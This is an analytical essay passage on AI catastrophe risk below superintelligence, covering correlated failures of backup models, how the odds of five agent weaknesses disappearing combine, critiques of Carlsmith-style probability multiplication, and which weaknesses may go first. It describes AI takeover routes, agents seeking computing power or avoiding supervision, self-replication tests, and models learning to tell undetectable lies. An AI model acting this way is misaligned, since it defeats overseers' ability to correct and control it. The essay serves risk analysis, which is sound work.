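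*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that agents from different firms may adopt similar strategies without communicating, because their models are similar and were trained on overlapping data. Many critical services also depend on the same few cloud and model providers. But *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, reports that most application developers keep a backup with a different provider, so one provider's failure would not stop every service.

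A backup helps less if it tends to fail at the same time as the main system. Suppose a hospital's main AI system and its backup each fail on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, both fail on 0.01% of days, or about once in 27 years. If the backup fails on half the days when the main system does, both fail on 0.5% of days, or nearly twice a year.

Separately built programs can share faults. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested 27 programs that different people had written from the same specification, and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would by chance. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a recent repetition with AI coding agents, in which 23 models were used to write 48 programs that also had substantial failures in common. The paper also cites evidence that the errors of different models become more alike as the models become more capable.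 If that continues, better models will fail less often, but a backup model from another company will protect against fewer of the remaining failures.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, question the general case against making all decisions of one kind with one algorithm. They think a quick comparison with single-crop farming should not convince anyone. If several algorithms are available, for example, everyone could use the same combination of them, which can perform at least as well as using them separately. This is a good reply to the claim that uniformity is bad in itself, but it requires several different models. Copies of one model may all make the same mistake, however many are combined.

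Fixing a weakness can reduce one danger and increase another. If developers gave a model values so firm that no prompt could change them, it might refuse its operator's orders to help with a coup. But its copies would then share aims that people could not easily correct, which is one of the conditions for an AI takeover. Making models resist hostile text involves less of a trade-off, because it would make jailbreaks and hijackings rarer, though it would also remove one possible way for people to stop hostile copies.

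### How the odds combine

Suppose each of the five weaknesses has a 50% chance of being overcome within, say, ten years. The chance that a route to catastrophe becomes possible then depends on how many weaknesses must be overcome for that route and whether they tend to be overcome together.

If a route needs all five weaknesses to disappear, and they are independent, the chance is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If a common cause decides all five, the chance is 50%. A route that needs only two independent weaknesses to disappear has a 25% chance. The middle row below assumes a one in five chance that a common cause decides all of them, and that otherwise they are independent.

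| How the weaknesses go | Route that needs all five gone | Route that needs two gone |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 3% | 25% |
| One in five chance of a common cause | 12.5% | 30% |
| All together | 50% | 50% |

Even a modest chance of a common cause quadruples the chance that the route that needs all five becomes available, but it hardly changes the chance for the route that needs two. For a catastrophe to happen, someone would still have to attempt the route or something would have to go wrong.

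There is evidence that one weakness, vulnerability to attacks, is partly independent of general progress. AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in resistance, which depended mostly on how much effort the developer had put into defences. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found a similarly weak link between capability and resistance to hijacking across 19 models.

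But both results compare models with one another, and don't show whether the five weaknesses will disappear in the same decade. An investment boom could pay for better defences, better memory and more robots at once, and AI systems that could do most AI research could speed up work on all of these. Removing one weakness can also make others easier to remove, since copies that obtained their own servers could keep their own notes and write their own prompts. The weaknesses are therefore unlikely to be fully independent, but they are also unlikely to all disappear together, because building factories and power stations takes much longer than updating software.

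The number of weaknesses that must be fixed is just as important. A takeover probably doesn't require fixing all five, because copies can work around some of them with notes or hired help. It does seem to require a common aim and a safe place to run, so it is closer to the column for two weaknesses. A coup by an operator may not require fixing any of them.

### Does multiplying steps understate the risk?

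Many estimates of AI risk multiply the probabilities of several steps, and critics object that this makes the estimates too low. Carlsmith (2021) applied the method to six premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He put the chance that sufficiently capable AI systems would become feasible by 2070 at 65%, and the chance that people would then have strong incentives to build them at 80%. Multiplying these by his probabilities for the other four premises gave about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning one that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. A year later he had raised his estimate to more than 10%.

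Carlsmith discusses three ways in which such a calculation can go wrong:

- People find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have really happened, so they treat later steps as less connected to them than they are.
- People hesitate to give any step a very high probability, so adding steps lowers the result. Someone who never goes above 90% will get 53% for six steps that are all certain, and 35% for ten.
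- The conclusion can come true even if one of the steps doesn't, so the result is at best a lower limit.

The five weaknesses illustrate the first problem. Someone who expects forgetting to last for twenty years, and then sees researchers solve it in two, has learned that AI progress is faster than they thought, so they should expect the other weaknesses to disappear sooner too. Multiplying the probabilities is valid if each one already takes the earlier steps into account. If the weaknesses all disappear together, for example, the correct probabilities are 50% for the first and 100% for each of the others.

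The third problem arises when a takeover could succeed in more than one way. Suppose it could succeed once either of two separate pairs of weaknesses had disappeared, and each pair had a 25% chance of disappearing. The chance that a takeover could succeed would then be 1 − 0.75², or about 44%.

Using fewer steps does not reliably fix this. As Carlsmith points out, a short argument can obscure how many things have to happen, and some outcomes really do require many things. A list of steps can also make the risk look too high if each step is the failure of a protection and the list omits a protection that would have held. A list of five weaknesses has this problem, because police, rival AI systems and people who refuse to cooperate could still stop a takeover even if all five disappeared.

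### Is "no smarter than the best humans" still a clear limit?

The limit that defines a catastrophe below superintelligence becomes harder to apply as the weaknesses disappear.

*Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay on AI risk, sets out to show that AI would be dangerous without advanced nanotechnology, runaway self-improvement or superhuman powers of manipulation. Yet the system it describes can do any mental task that any living human can do, a hundred times faster, and it plans better than people do. Even without the better planning, it would surpass any human, because no one is a leading chemist, lawyer and programmer at once. At a hundred times human speed, it would also do the work of a 40-year career in about five months.

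A sceptic could turn this into an objection to the whole idea of a catastrophe below superintelligence:

1. While today's weaknesses remain, a copy is worth less than a capable human.
2. Once they have gone, a copy that reasons as well as the best humans will also have lasting memory, robust judgement and all the digital advantages.
3. Such a copy is smarter overall than any human.
4. So there is never a time when a copy is worth a capable human without being smarter than all of them.

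If this is right, Karnofsky's argument describes a stage of AI development that will never exist.

The first two premises describe only the beginning and the end of a process. The weaknesses are likely to shrink at different speeds, so there could be years in which copies have good memories but are still easy to deceive, or the reverse. During that time, a copy could be more useful than a human in some jobs and much less useful in others. Misuse and widespread failure also don't require each copy to be as useful as a capable human.

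The third premise depends on what "smarter overall" means. *Set Sail For Fail?* quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who thinks general intelligence is a meaningless idea because whether a strategy is intelligent depends on the goal and the surroundings. The essay replies that some systems can still achieve a much wider range of goals than others, and it compares AI systems with armies, where one can be stronger overall without being better in every respect. Carlsmith similarly notes that a mansion can be a better place to live than a shack even though houses differ in many ways.

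These comparisons are convincing when one side is far ahead, but any single threshold will be rough because AI abilities are so uneven. Go programs already far exceed the best humans at Go, and language models read faster than anyone, yet both fail at things people find easy. Carlsmith avoids this problem by asking only whether a system beats the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion.

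It may be more useful to limit the methods that AI systems can use, by assuming that they do only what a large, well-organised group of human experts could plan and carry out, given enough time. This rules out inventions that nobody can foresee, and excluding those is the main reason for discussing AI below superintelligence. It also fits Karnofsky's argument, which depends on numbers and coordination. But a very large population of AI systems working at high speed might in time invent things that no human group has thought of, so this limit would also become less clear.

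The sceptic's objection would be little comfort even if it were correct. If AI copies go straight from being worth less than a human to being smarter than any human, people will face a more dangerous population of AIs with less warning.

### Which weaknesses go first

If the five weaknesses disappear over ten years, the order in which they disappear could determine whether people have several years to respond or only weeks.

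Suppose forgetting is the first weakness to be fixed. Models learn from their work and carry out projects lasting months, but they still run only in data centres that their operators control, and robots are still clumsy. Some of the agents try to get more computing power or avoid supervision. Because they can't yet run anywhere else, operators can stop them, study what happened and retrain the models. Carlsmith calls such early failures warning shots, and thinks serious ones could lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements. If copies can first run beyond their operators' control five years later, and new laws take two years, the laws will be in force before that happens.

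In another scenario, dependence on the operator disappears first. A developer publishes the weights of a capable model, or thieves steal them, while the model still forgets its work between sessions. Hardly anyone worries, because the copies get stuck on long projects. Meanwhile, companies and governments put AI systems in charge of essential services. Then researchers publish a cheap software change that gives existing models lasting memory, and users install it within weeks. Copies that nobody can recall now have lasting memory, and a law that takes two years to pass would come far too late to prevent it.

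Sienicki and Sienicki describe the difference as a matter of timing. They say important new abilities may cause a problem when they arrive faster than people can assess them and respond, but a slow response does no harm if existing safeguards already cover the new ability. In the second sequence, one such safeguard would have been a rule that kept the weights secure until models had passed tests with lasting memory added.

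There is some evidence that copies could gain the ability to leave their operators' hardware fairly early. AISI tests models on the skills needed for self-replication, such as passing identity checks and buying computing power. In early 2023, the best model succeeded in less than 5% of attempts. By the summer of 2025, two models had succeeded in more than 60%, though only in controlled tests. AISI argues that strong defences on the most capable models can create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know about a dangerous ability but most criminals can't yet use it.

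In the sequence that starts with memory, there may be fewer warning shots than people expect. Carlsmith notes that an agent could understand how to avoid getting caught almost as soon as it understands why more power would be useful, leaving only a short period in which agents misbehave openly. Developers who punish a model for lying may also only teach it to tell lies they can't detect.

People may also see a warning and do too little about it. Carlsmith compares AI with climate change, which is still getting worse even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and governments discussed it at the highest level from the late 1960s. But he also notes that nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to use much less nuclear power. The training pauses of 2026 show that AI companies can react within weeks, at least when the danger comes from their own research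 models.

The danger of widespread failure depends largely on whether models become hard to hijack before society comes to rely on them. If banks and power companies wait until models reliably resist hostile text, and test their backups first, an attack might interrupt some services for a day. If they connect agents throughout their systems now and hope that models improve, the same attack could stop payments and electricity together, and engineers would have to restore both without the AI tools they normally use.
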